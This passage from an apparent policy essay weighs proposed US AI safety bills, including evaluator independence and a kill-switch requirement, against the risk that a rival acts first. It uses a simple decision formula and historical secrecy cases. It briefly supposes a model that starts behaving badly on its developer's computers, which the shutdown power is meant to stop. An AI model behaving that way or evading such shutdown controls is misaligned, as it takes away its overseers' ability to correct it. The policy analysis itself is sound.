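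*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If METR's trend continued, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. All three proposals will have to start again in the new Congress in January.

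The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be well placed to catch a company hiding a dangerous model from the government. They would be much less useful if the president were involved in hiding it, because they would work for a department the president controls. MONITOR and FRONTIER would have independent organisations do the testing, which helps, but an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators would be harder to silence if they could report to a few members of both parties in Congress and if neither the company nor the president could dismiss them.

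A different bill is meant to make mistakes easier to reverse. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a requirement that developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. In the earlier example, the aim is to reduce a loss of 150 to a loss of 20. The requirement would help with a model that starts behaving badly on its developer's own computers, but it could not bring back a stolen copy or undo an attack that had already succeeded.

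### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The calculation so far treats a missed opportunity as one that nobody else takes. In a contest between states, a rival may take it, and the loss may also be permanent. The OECD discusses the same difficulty with climate change, where a government that waits for better science avoids wasting money but allows warming that it cannot reverse.

Suppose that if a rival acts first, which happens with probability v during the review, it costs the country L, and that acting at once would prevent this. The review is then the better choice only if

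v < 35 / (70 + L)

The limit is one half when L is 0, as before, but it falls to about 21 per cent when L is 100 and about 3 per cent when L is 1,000. An official who believes a rival is close to a decisive weapon can therefore accept everything Arrow and Fisher proved and still refuse to wait.

Such deadlines can be real. In the spring of 2007, Israel showed American officials evidence that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor. Bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates, so it could be destroyed safely only before then. Israel bombed it in September, and Syria never had a working reactor there. A public debate would have warned Syria, but the two governments discussed the evidence in secret for months without a leak, so even in this case there was time for some outsiders to examine the plan.

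The length of the review matters a great deal. If the rival has a 2 per cent chance of acting in any week, a review can last eleven weeks when L is 100, but only one week when L is 1,000. The objection is therefore a good reason to make reviews fast, but it justifies skipping them only when the danger is both very large and very close.

Officials are not especially good at judging a rival's progress. The CIA expected a Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. A decade later, American officials feared a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, when the Soviet Union had only a handful. The officials who want to act usually also supply the estimate of the rival's progress, so somebody else should check it before anyone uses it to justify skipping every other check.

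Wider consultation can also lead to leaks. In June 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House committee on military affairs, told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too shallow. The admiral in charge of the submarines later estimated that the remark had led to the loss of ten of them and 800 men, although it is unclear whether Japan's navy ever heard of it. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) adds that a leak can also deprive a country of future warnings, because an enemy who learns that somebody is reading its codes will change them.

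But Chinen finds the argument for secrecy weaker than it often sounds. Protecting a source is only as important as the intelligence it provides, and that intelligence may have little influence on the decision. He would give little weight to claims of secrecy when officials cannot answer hard questions about them, especially before a war.

Telling a few legislators also adds fairly little risk. Even if each were a hundred times as likely to talk as Grimes's higher estimate suggests, telling eight of them a month before an operation would add less than a 2 per cent chance of a leak. The congressional leaders who knew about the Manhattan Project kept the secret, while scientists working on it gave the bomb's design to Moscow.

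With AI, the fear of losing a race is the main reason to resist prior checks. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a long review of every American model could use up the lead. A law that applied to all American companies would at least stop them from using each other as an excuse to avoid review. The race with foreign developers would remain, but many people in the industry would like to slow it down. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If rivals could verify that each was holding back, instead of relying on each other's word, v would fall and there would be more time for review.

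The proposed limits on nuclear first use still let the president decide alone when missiles are incoming. AI developers usually have much more time than that. Evaluators already working inside a company could examine early versions of a model during the months of training, so that the final review would delay the company by days or weeks.
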